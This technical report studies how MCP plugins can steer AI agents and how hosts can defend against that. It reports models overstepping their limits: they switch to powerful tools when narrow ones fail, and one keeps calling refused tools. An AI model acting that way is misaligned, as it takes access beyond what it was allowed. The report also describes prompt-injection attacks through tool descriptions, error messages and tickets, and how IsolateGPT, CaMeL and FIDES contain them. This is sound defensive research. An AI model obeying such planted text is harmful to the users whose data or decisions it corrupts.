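Fixed limits matter partly because models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool for a job. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested this under attack with ten real MCP servers, whose 122 sensitive tools managed files, email and cloud systems, among other things. They combined 100 ordinary requests with planted instructions and ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose its tools one step at a time, and 79.05% when it made a plan first. The average was 84.80% for these agents, which had no protection beyond the model's own judgement.

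Models also use excess privilege when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), each of 544 simulated tasks offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying every suitable narrow one in more than 30% of tasks. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, and one model became worse.

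Telling the model each tool's privilege level helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a privilege label to every tool in the same tasks. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but many models tried the narrow tools only once each before moving to a powerful one. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level. With both, Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, finishing 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools in any condition, but it often stopped after the errors and finished only about a fifth of the tasks without help. A host that adds labels should write them itself, because a plugin's author could understate a tool's power.

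Skills have a similar problem. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a skill's full instructions and asked which tools they would use. GPT-5.5 chose tools beyond the minimum in 47.9% of cases and gave no usable answer in another 14.6%. The models named tools without running them, and the benchmark deliberately offered tempting alternatives, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work. In Tu and Tu's tests, a small model running real commands in a container exceeded the authority it needed in 4.56% of attempts. Further training reduced this to 0.79%, but Tu and Tu still recommend permission checks and sandboxes around the trained model.

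For the release-notes agent, the most useful precaution is to leave powerful alternatives to `read_file` out of the tool list. If `read_file` times out and the model also has a general shell tool, it may well use the shell to read the change log, with whatever wider access the shell allows. Without the shell, it can only retry the file server or report that the read failed.

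## Keeping one plugin's text from steering another

The ticket tool and the file server may have separate sandboxes and permissions, but the model reads a customer's ticket and the company's change log in one context before it chooses the next call. Text in the ticket can therefore affect how the model uses the file server.

### How separate plugins meet in one context

The host loads every plugin's description before any tool runs, so descriptions are the first way one plugin can influence another. Jing and colleagues point out that descriptions and other metadata can bias the model's choice of tool at this stage. A hostile description can work even if the model never calls its tool. The puppet attack that AgentBound failed to stop also worked through a description.

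Results such as ticket bodies and web pages stay in the context while the model works with other plugins. Error messages do too, and they are harder to handle because a helpful one includes instructions for what to do next. If the ticket tool returns the error "version number must have three parts", the model should correct the number and try again. A hostile server can put a harmful request in an error message, where it will look like ordinary troubleshooting.

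Two plugins may offer tools with the same name. If the file server and the web-fetch service both offer `read_file`, a call to `read_file` does not identify which one should receive it. A host that uses the latest definition could send a private file path to an outside company, and a plugin's developer could choose the name on purpose to receive such calls. According to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stops with an error when names collide, while Claude Code adds a unique identifier to each tool's name. The person who runs the agent should choose these identifiers, because a hostile server could otherwise use the file server's name.

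Even when identifiers route every call correctly, the model still has to choose between similar tools. If it is offered both `search_web` and `web_search`, it may pick either, and the more persuasive description may determine which. The simplest remedy is to offer one tool for each job.

Many hosts also tell the model, in the system prompt, to ignore instructions in tool output. Pirch and colleagues note that only the model applies this instruction, so later text can override it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks defeated more than a dozen defences based on training or filtering. These measures probably still stop some attacks, but a host that needs a guarantee has to control which text reaches which model.

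### Interference without an attacker

Plugins can interfere with each other even when none is malicious. Microsoft uses the term tool-space interference for tools that are reasonable on their own but make an agent less effective together. Its example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a task. If a developer adds a GitHub server, the system can reach GitHub through that server, a browser or the command line. Switching branches in the browser does not switch them on the command line, so the agents can have conflicting information about which version they are editing.

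In 2025 Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries and found 775 tools whose names collided with another tool's. The most common was `search`, which 32 servers offered. MCP had no formal namespaces at the time, so each host had to find its own way to handle collisions.

A long tool result can also push every other plugin's text out of the context. Half the tools Microsoft tested returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5's context could hold. Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256, and Microsoft cites research in which a large set of tools cut some models' performance by up to 85%. The host can summarise long results or split them into pages, and can load only the tools a task needs.

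Plugins can also contain incompatible instructions for the model. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built two plugins, which they call apps. Creative Muse, a fiction-writing assistant, included instructions to treat every later request as a story prompt. Symptom Solver included instructions to diagnose patients and stick to facts. When a user reported fatigue and persistent pain, an agent with both apps tried to follow both sets of instructions, and its answer mixed a tale about a mysterious entity called Fatigue with some medical suggestions. Neither app was malicious, though both used very forceful language.

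In a similar test involving private data, a user gave a medical app details of recent heart surgery, then asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description called for any personal information already on record, without specifying which kind, so the model shared the details of the surgery with the travel app.

### How IsolateGPT separates plugins

IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and sends all communication through a central hub. Fixed programs called operators handle the messages. These contain no language model, so nothing written in a message can change how they work. A request passes through the system as follows:

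1. The hub operator receives the user's request.
2. The hub's planner, which is a language model, reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the installed apps. It selects an app for the job and any others that may have to help.
3. The hub's memory finds the data this app needs, and the hub operator asks the user before sharing it.
4. The hub operator starts a spoke, which is a separate process containing the app, a model instance, a memory and a spoke operator. The spoke's model reads this app's description, along with a general list of functions that other apps could provide.
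5. If the spoke needs help, its operator asks the hub for a function, such as finding a file. The hub operator replies with the required format for the request and the response.
6. The spoke's model fills in the request. The hub operator shows it to the user, adding a warning if the hub's own plan did not include this collaboration.
7. If the user agrees, the hub operator passes the request to the other spoke. That spoke does the work, and its response returns the same way, again with the user's consent.

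Spokes can't contact each other directly, and the operators drop any message in the wrong format. The operators can check a date or a whole number automatically, but they can't detect a hostile instruction in a sentence, so a person has to read free text. Wu and colleagues suggest that web addresses could also pass automatically. That seems unwise without a list of permitted addresses, because a model can put confidential text into an address.

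Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. The user asks for the cheaper ride, but Quick Ride's description includes an instruction to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. In the shared design, the model reads both descriptions, gets both fares and follows the instruction. If Metro Hail's fare were $22 and Quick Ride's were $28, the agent would compare $32 with $28 and recommend Quick Ride, the more expensive ride.

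In IsolateGPT, the hub's planner determines that neither app needs data from the other, so each runs in its own spoke. The model in Quick Ride's spoke reads the instruction, but Metro Hail's fare never reaches that spoke. A spoke with no app then compares the two fares. An app that can return only a number can't pass an instruction into this comparison, but a free-text reply could include the same sentence.

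### What the IsolateGPT tests measured

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had the same features but no isolation. They used 1,598 attacks, taking most from InjecAgent, a public benchmark, and adding 544 that tried to steal data from the system's memory. The results are from 2024–25 with GPT-4, and newer models resist many simple attacks better.

In the shared design, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Stealing another app's data usually required two steps, such as reading a file and then sending it. Once the model had taken the first step, it took the second about 80% of the time.

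In IsolateGPT, a permission dialog appeared in 7.6% of the attacks tested, always with a warning. An attack that reaches the dialog still needs the user's approval, so the success rate could range from zero, if users refused every request, to as much as 7.6%, if they approved every one. Claude Code's users approve most of their permission prompts, so the true rate could be close to the upper figure, although an explicit warning should make people more careful. Wu and colleagues did not measure how people answered the dialogs. The tests also included no legitimate requests, so the perfect warning rate does not show how often the hub would warn about one.

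Isolation did not make the agent worse at its tasks. Both versions gave a correct final answer to every request that used one app or several independent apps, and to 95% of those where apps had to work together. The overhead was under 30% for 75.73% of the 103 queries, but an agent with several plugins should expect more, because 42 of the queries used no app. Requests that used several independent apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, and those where apps worked together took 49 instead of 25. Each spoke started from scratch and made its own plan, so a system that keeps its spokes running would be faster. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run as the version without isolation.

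Attacks within a single app were out of scope for IsolateGPT. A malicious email can still take over the model in the email app's spoke, and the system is designed only to confine the damage to that spoke. In the release-notes agent, one hostile ticket could still affect how the ticket tool's model describes the other tickets.

The hub is itself vulnerable because its planner reads every app's description. Wu and colleagues assumed these descriptions had been vetted. *ACE* (2025) shows that a malicious description can manipulate the planner, and that malicious app outputs can disrupt or take over the plan's execution. It proposes making the plan from trusted components alone and checking it against security policies before running it.

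### Planning before reading

An agent that settles its plan before reading any plugin output can't pick up new steps from that output. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this design and suggests giving the agent only the tool that its current step requires. It also acknowledges that plugin output can still affect what the agent writes while following a fixed plan. If the plan is to summarise a web report and email the summary to the chief executive, a hostile page can't add another recipient, but it can put a harmful link in the summary.

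CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, develops the idea further with two models and a program that supervises them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan as a short Python program. It never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the returned text but has no tools. For the release-notes agent, a simplified plan might look like this:

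```python
log    = files.read_file("CHANGELOG.md")
closed = tickets.closed_in("4.2.0")
notes  = quarantined("Write release notes from this.", log, closed)
files.write_draft(notes)
```

If a ticket contains a request for the internal configuration file, the quarantined model may well try to comply, but no line of the program reads that file. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before every tool call. For example, it could refuse to send private data to someone who has no right to read it.

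The protection is weaker when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applications to a coworker. A planted instruction in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model planned an extra email to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own rules. IsolateGPT may have a similar gap, because a model in one spoke acts on a request written by a model in another.

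The fix, called multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model has no access to the contents of the variables.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested each design with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. They also ran 97 tasks with no attack to see how much useful work each design prevented.

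| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks it did not refuse) | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

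GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed the protection most, but completed about two-thirds fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had a much smaller drop, but it had resisted every attack in the test even without the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as immunity, because more adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that agents using CaMeL perform tasks about as well as unprotected agents. On these figures, that is roughly true only for the strongest models.

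Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to write its plan without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can look up an unexpected reference it finds in a ticket, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. The privileged model also has to know each result's structure in advance. Output schemas are optional in MCP, so someone may have to write them before CaMeL can work well.

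Untrusted data can still affect which planned branch the program takes. The interpreter also has a known flaw that can make it fail to track untrusted data when that data affects a value only by determining whether a line runs.

### Labels on data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes but keeps a label on everything it handles. The label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* is trusted only if both sources are, and its permitted readers are

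R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Suppose the change log is trusted and open to developers and managers, while a ticket is untrusted and open to developers and support staff. A draft based on both is untrusted, and only developers may read it.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks two kinds of rule. A call with serious consequences must come from a trusted context, and a call that sends data out may send it only to permitted readers. The agent can save the draft, even though it contains untrusted text, if the decision to save it came from a trusted context. Publishing the draft would break the rule about readers, so a developer has to approve it.

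FIDES replaces untrusted results with variable names. Otherwise, the planning model would read every ticket directly, its context would soon become untrusted, and FIDES would block most useful actions. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading the contents, or query a quarantined model about them. It can also open the variable, but then its whole context takes on the label of the contents.

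Costa and colleagues also propose limiting the form of the quarantined model's answers. A yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy might let the planner act on it. The answer can still be wrong, because a hostile ticket might cause the quarantined model to return a false "no" to the question of whether a bug affects customers.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and never with them on. The checks and hidden results also stopped some legitimate work, reducing the share of office tasks completed from 75% to 59% and of messaging tasks from 93% to 48%.

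Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, object that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of label tracking, because the unprotected agent gets credit for actions that a real product would ask a person to approve. They therefore counted the approvals each agent would need in the tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals, while FIDES needed about 19.

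The paper's own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). When nobody was available to give approval, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

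Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text as trustworthy instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But that decision is riskier, because the user has to notice anything suspicious in the whole email before the agent acts on it.

FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeL all assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned description can still reach the planning model. This is a serious gap for third-party plugins. The host can narrow this gap by showing the planning model only stored, approved descriptions or, better, short ones that the agent's developers wrote. The host should also assign the labels, since a hostile plugin would label its own output as trusted.

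### Free text that the task needs

Release notes need free text because a list of ticket numbers would not help customers. The three designs handle that text differently.

| Design | What reads the text | What the text can still affect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | The receiving spoke's model, after the user approves the message | Anything that spoke can do | A person has to judge the text |
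| CaMeL | A quarantined model with no tools | The content of later calls, and the choice between planned branches | The planner cannot react to something it did not expect |
| FIDES | A quarantined model, or the planner if it opens the variable | The content of later calls, and after opening, any action that the policy allows | Opening the text leads to blocked calls or more approvals |

None of these defenses ensures that the text is accurate. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent makes no forbidden call, but the user still gets a useless result. If the quarantined model reads 20 tickets together, one ticket can contain an instruction to leave out the other 19.

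The host can reduce this risk by using a fresh model instance for each ticket. A hostile ticket can then spoil its own summary but not the others. This also helps with attacks within one plugin, which IsolateGPT left out of scope.

### Contexts for the release-notes agent

The release-notes agent does much the same job for every version, so it doesn't need a model to plan its tool calls. Its developers can write the sequence as ordinary code, which gives most of CaMeL's protection without the planning failures. The code reads the change log, collects the ticket numbers and links, calls the plugins, and saves the draft. Models only read and write text and can't call tools. Requests outside this routine would need a separate agent or a planner like CaMeL's.

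The change log and the house-style skill can share the writing context, where a model drafts the notes, if company staff control both, because the company would follow the text in either one anyway. If outside contributors can edit the change log, the host should treat it like a ticket. Each ticket and each web page gets its own reading context, which contains no other plugin's text and passes on only the following:

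| Source | Typed fields | Free text that reaches the writing context |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Version number, ticket numbers, links | The entries for this version |
| Each ticket | Ticket number, kind of change from a fixed list, whether customers are affected | One summary sentence, marked as untrusted |
| Each web page | The link, whether the page supports the change (yes, no or unclear), a security identifier if there is one | None |
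| Checking script | Rule number and line number | None |

The ticket number and the link should come from the code that made the call, because a model could copy them wrongly or follow a planted request to change them. The code should also check that each remaining field has a permitted value. If a plugin returns an error, the calling code passes on a short error code from a fixed list and logs the original message for the developers.

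For a release with 20 tickets and five linked pages, this design needs 25 short reading calls, which can run in parallel, and at least one more call to write the draft. A shared context would need fewer calls, but the model would have to reread the earlier tickets and pages at each step, so the difference in compute may be small.

The ticket summaries are the weakest point, because they are the only free text from strangers that reaches the writing context. A hostile summary could still make the draft misleading, and an ordinary one could include a customer's name. The code can shorten the summaries and remove links, but the developer still has to compare the draft with the tickets before publishing it.

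## How different tools fail, and what the agent sees

The release-notes agent must detect a plugin's failure before it can turn the error into a short code. This can be difficult because failures reach an MCP client in four forms, and some look like success.

### Four forms of failure

With a transport failure, the client gets no usable reply. Adobe's *Transport errors* (2026) lists typical causes, including a wrong address, a firewall, a gateway error and a local server that cannot start. The server sends nothing, so the client's own SDK has to produce the error. If the ticket tool never answers, the TypeScript SDK reports something like this:

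```text
REQUEST_TIMEOUT: Request timed out
```

The Model Context Protocol specification assigns no codes to such local errors, so each SDK uses its own names for them. Developers only have to make sure these errors can't be mistaken for errors from the server.

A protocol error is a reply that rejects the request itself, for example because the model misspelled the name of a tool:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12,
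 "error": {"code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: read_fil"}}
```

A tool error means that the server accepted the request but could not do the work. It arrives inside a normal result, and only the field `isError` marks it as a failure:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 13,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": true,
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "No release 4.2. Version numbers have three parts."}]}}
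```

According to the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should show tool errors to the model so it can correct the call and try again. Showing it protocol errors is optional, because the model is less likely to be able to fix them.

The fourth form is a success-shaped error. The text reports a failure, but the typed fields describe a success:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 14,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": false,
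   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "Error: could not reach the ticket system"}]}}
```

Software that checks only `isError` would treat an error message as a valid result, such as a ticket, where a person would notice the problem at once. This usually happens when a tool returns its error message as an ordinary string. *Handling errors*, in the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation, tells developers never to return errors this way.

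A silent failure looks like a successful result. The mildest kind is a success-shaped error, because its text at least mentions an error. Other silent failures give no sign that anything went wrong, such as when the ticket tool returns only the first page of tickets or the web-fetch service returns a site's login page instead of the article.

### What the SDKs change on the way

Most plugin authors don't write these messages themselves. They raise an exception, and the SDK determines which form the message takes. The current Python and TypeScript SDKs handle this differently, as described in the Model Context Protocol's Python guide and its TypeScript counterpart, *Errors*.

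| What the tool's code does | Python SDK | TypeScript SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a failure it expected | Tool error with the author's message | Tool error with the author's message |
| Raises a protocol error | Protocol error | Tool error with the same message |
| Crashes with an unexpected exception | Tool error with only the tool's name; the details go to the server's log | Tool error with the exception's message |
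| Returns an error as ordinary text | Success | Success |

The third row matters most for isolation. An exception from a database library may contain a query, a file path or part of a customer's ticket. The Python SDK keeps this text on the server because it may reveal how the server works, but the model then receives only a notice that the call failed. The TypeScript SDK puts the text into the model's context, which gives the model more to work with, but the plugin's author never reviewed that text. It also skips the check against the tool's output schema when a result is marked as an error, so even a strict schema doesn't limit what an error can contain.

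Servers can also report the same model mistake in different ways. The specification classifies a call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting* for Python, the Python SDK returns a tool error, so client code that expects an exception won't catch one. For invalid arguments, earlier revisions of the specification were ambiguous about whether these were protocol or tool errors. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* proposed making them all tool errors so that models could read the message and correct themselves. The current revision does this, but older servers may still return protocol errors.

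Version 1 of the TypeScript SDK for Model Context Protocol (MCP) listed timeouts alongside real protocol errors, so a host that still runs it could mistake its own timeout for a reply from the server. MCP's notes on version 2 describe moving timeouts to a separate list of local errors.

A local server can break its connection by printing a debugging message, because everything it writes to standard output over stdio has to be a protocol message. Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting* for TypeScript explains that a single stray line makes the host report invalid JSON. Model Context Protocol's Python documentation notes that some hosts instead drop the connection and then display a server with nothing in it. An operator who sees an empty tool list might reasonably suspect the manifest or the permissions rather than a logging statement.

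### One bug behind six boundaries

What the client receives also depends on where the plugin runs. Suppose a bug makes the ticket tool download every attachment when it needs only the text. The table shows what this bug does in six arrangements. The error names come from Model Context Protocol's list of local errors in the TypeScript SDK, and the rest follows from how each boundary works.

| Where the tool runs | What happens | What the client receives | Where the cause is on record |
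|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Memory runs out | An exception, or nothing if the whole agent stops | The agent's own log, with the line of code that failed |
| In a child process | The process dies | `CONNECTION_CLOSED` | The exit status, which the host can read |
| In a container with a memory limit | The kernel kills the process | `CONNECTION_CLOSED` | The container software's record of an out-of-memory kill |
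| In a WebAssembly module | The module cannot get more memory and traps, which means the runtime stops it | An error from the runtime | The runtime's error message, which is often generic |
| Behind a network proxy | The proxy refuses to contact the server that stores the attachments | A tool error such as "403 Forbidden" | The proxy's log |
| On a remote server | The download is still running when the client gives up | `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` | The operator's log, which the host cannot read |

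Isolating a tool makes its bugs less destructive but harder to diagnose. If the tool runs in the agent's own process, a bug can stop the whole agent, but the log may show the exact line of code that failed. If the tool runs on a remote server, the agent keeps running, but the client has no record of what caused the failure or whether the server finished the job after the request timed out.

A dead child process and a killed container look the same to the client, although they may need different remedies. The host can tell them apart only from the container software's records, so it has to read those before cleaning up the container.

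### When a sandbox denial looks like a tool error

When a sandbox blocks an operation, it usually returns an error to the plugin, which then reports a failure with its own error message. The client receives an ordinary tool error, which may not mention the policy that caused it.

If the model requests a file from the hidden internal configuration folder, the file server finds an empty folder and reports that the file does not exist. If an operating-system policy blocks the folder instead, the server gets "permission denied", and if its author hasn't planned for this, the exception may go uncaught. With the Python SDK, the model then receives only "Error executing tool read_file", the same message it would get after a programming mistake.

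Refusals by a network proxy can also mislead people. The ticket tool cannot easily distinguish a "403 Forbidden" reply sent by the company's proxy from one sent by the ticket system. A developer who blames the ticket system may issue a more powerful token, which would widen the plugin's access without fixing the fault. A 403 can also be ambiguous when the client connects to a remote server. According to the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript guide, it can mean a blocked network address, an organisation's policy or a revoked key.

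Models handled such refusals badly in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents with deliberately broken tools. In one run, all three of an agent's tools permanently refused access. The model wrote that this might be a permission problem and that it could stop, but it kept calling the tools with slightly different parameters until it ran out of turns. The model did not work out whether a failure was permanent or temporary in any of the reasoning traces examined. A model that misreads a denial may also look for another way, as in the earlier tests where models turned to more powerful tools after errors.

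The host can avoid this confusion by reporting denials itself. The sandbox and the proxy log what they refuse, so the calling code can match those logs to the failed call and return a code such as `blocked_by_policy` to the agent. The calling code should not rely on the plugin's own error messages to identify denials, because a hostile server could fake a sandbox error to persuade the agent to repeat the call with the sandbox off.

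### What software can learn from an error

A client that detects a failed call must still choose whether to correct the request, log in, wait, try another tool or stop. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) tested how much the error itself helps with this choice. Mehan took a stratified random sample of 54 repositories from a snapshot of the official MCP registry. Fifteen advertised a remote server, and ten of those servers accepted a connection.

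Mehan then provoked harmless failures by calling a tool that did not exist, sending an argument of the wrong type to a tool that appeared to be read-only, or sending a value that no record would match. Of the 21 failures, eight arrived as protocol errors, ten as tool errors and three as success-shaped errors. Mehan read each one twice, first using only the typed fields and then also the text.

| What the error reveals | Typed fields only | Typed fields and text |
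|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 | 21 |
| Which broad kind of response to try | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, parameter or credential is at fault | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when repeating the call is safe | 0 | 0 |

All eight failures in the second row had the code -32602, which means that something is wrong with the request. Five were calls to nonexistent tools and three had invalid arguments, so software could not tell from the code which problem had occurred. The failures of the other five calls to nonexistent tools came back as results, which shows how little agreement there is on the form of even a simple error.

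The error text usually named the cause, but using it means letting a model interpret words supplied by the plugin, so a hostile server could name any cause. Server developers also seem to rely on text. In ten repositories, Mehan found 12 places where production code constructed a tool error, and all 12 put the explanation in text. Five wrote it as JSON inside the text, which software could read only if it was written for that server's private format.

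Other protocols separate the information software needs to handle an error from the explanation of it. HTTP, for example, lets a server specify in a header how long a client should wait before retrying. Mehan proposes something similar for MCP. The host would receive a cause code and explicit claims about side effects and repeating the call, and the model would receive an explanation. The host would still have to check the server's claims before acting on them.

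Adding a cause code to the error message did not help two small models choose better responses. Each model chose a response five times for each of the 21 failures. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, picked the preferred response in 42 of 105 decisions from the plain error and in 39 with a code added. A version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters picked it in six and five. When the message included a sentence stating the recommended action, Llama followed it in all 105 decisions and Qwen in 30. Results from models this small are weak evidence about current agents, and cause codes are mainly useful to ordinary software, which can read them without a model.

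The audit's most important limit affects the last row of the table. Mehan avoided probes that could overload a server or change its data, so the sample contains no timeouts, rate limits or half-finished operations. Knowing whether a call is safe to repeat matters most after these failures, and some servers may report it when they occur. The typed fields still wouldn't help, because the current revision has no standard field for this information in a tool error.

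The sample is also small, and Mehan classified all the errors alone. The Python SDK had already converted them into its own format, so a few may have differed from what the servers sent. A client also has the original request and the tool's schema, which Mehan deliberately left out. The audit is good evidence that MCP errors lack typed information, but its counts don't establish rates for servers in general.

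### Two taxonomies of MCP faults

Mehan's probes show how errors arrive, but not what usually goes wrong, because Mehan chose the faults. In 2026, two groups read bug reports on GitHub to find out.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara et al., 2026) draws on the 200 repositories with the most fault reports, out of 473 that were actively maintained. The team filtered these reports by keyword, read 2,016 of them, and kept 833 in which an MCP server had failed while running. Two researchers independently coded every report and developed 11 main categories and 27 subcategories from what they found.

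Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied 279 repositories that use the Python SDK. They used language models to help find and summarise 3,282 bug reports, then used software to group the summaries by topic. Only 407 of the reports concerned MCP itself. Most of the rest described ordinary problems, such as those with user interfaces and databases.

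| | Owotogbe and colleagues | Taraghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | 833 reports of faults at run time | 407 bug reports, of which they later excluded 24 |
| How they sorted faults | By the part of MCP that goes wrong | By the place where a developer introduces or fixes the fault |
| Largest categories | Tools (23.0%), data and schemas (17.6%), state and configuration (17.2%) | Between server and tools (31.7%), between server and host (28.6%), the server's own setup (27.5%) |
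| What they left out | Build and environment errors, and faults in clients | Servers that do not use the Python SDK, and faults in the SDKs or models |

The two distributions differ partly because the groups excluded different reports. Owotogbe and colleagues discarded 489 reports about build or environment errors. Taraghi and colleagues kept such reports, and missing or incompatible packages in the server's environment alone accounted for 49 of them. They also found servers that failed because the host had not supplied a program or an environment variable. An overly strict sandbox causes the same symptoms, because it also hides programs and removes variables. An operator who sees one of these errors after adding a sandbox should test the server without the sandbox, on harmless data, before blaming the plugin.

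Both studies found that many failures happen after the tool has done its work. In each study's survey of MCP developers, about two-thirds of respondents had met problems with handling or passing on a tool's results. This was the most common fault in the survey by Taraghi and colleagues. In the other survey, with 55 respondents, only faults in running the tool were more common, at 73%.

Some of these result faults raise no error. One server that Owotogbe and colleagues describe accepted addresses with either hyphens or underscores but stored only one version, so requests with underscores returned an empty result even though the content existed. If the file server had this bug, the model would conclude that the repository contained no matching file, and no error handling would start.

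Both taxonomies are useful as checklists, but neither measures how often faults occur. They cover closed reports in public repositories, so they miss silent failures that nobody noticed. Owotogbe and colleagues also state that developers had met an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories. Their table implies about 12, since an average of 44% of respondents recognised each one. The survey listed 45 separate faults, so the figure of 20 probably refers to those.

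### MCP-Injector: breaking tools on purpose

Iannillo and colleagues used bug reports to decide which faults to create, then measured how agents handled them. Their tool, MCP-Injector, sits between the client and the server, so neither the agent nor the server needs changes. For each call, it reads the request, decides whether to cause a fault, forwards or alters the messages accordingly, and logs what it did.

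To make the faults realistic, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP repositories. GPT-4o classified each thread, and two researchers checked a sample of 117 and agreed closely with each other. About a quarter of the threads described a failure. The team sorted these into six failure modes and discarded those where the failure's duration was unclear, which left 13,824.

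| Failure mode | What MCP-Injector does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of the result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with other values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns a type of data that the schema forbids | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before replying | 1.5% |
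| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

In 91.3% of these cases the failure was permanent, recurring on every call until somebody fixed the cause. Another 8.0% were intermittent, and 0.75% happened only once. These are shares of reported failures, and developers who see a brief network fault usually retry without reporting it, so temporary failures are almost certainly more common in practice. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe the mix as a stress test. Their cases also come from the same pool of 1,774 repositories that Owotogbe and colleagues drew on, and the two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence about which faults are common.

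The experiment had 1,350 runs:

2 models × 3 agent frameworks × 3 conditions × 25 tasks × 3 repetitions = 1,350.

The experiment tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, under three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector but no faults, and with MCP-Injector causing faults. A judge model scored each finished run from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs got 0. MCP-Injector did not significantly change the scores when it caused no faults, so the drop in the third condition came from the faults.

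Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. Depending on the model and framework, 88–97% of runs still finished, but usually with a complete-looking answer of much lower quality. An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. Agents also tended to keep working with corrupted results. Runs with permanently incorrect output averaged 7.5 faulty calls, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent explicit errors.

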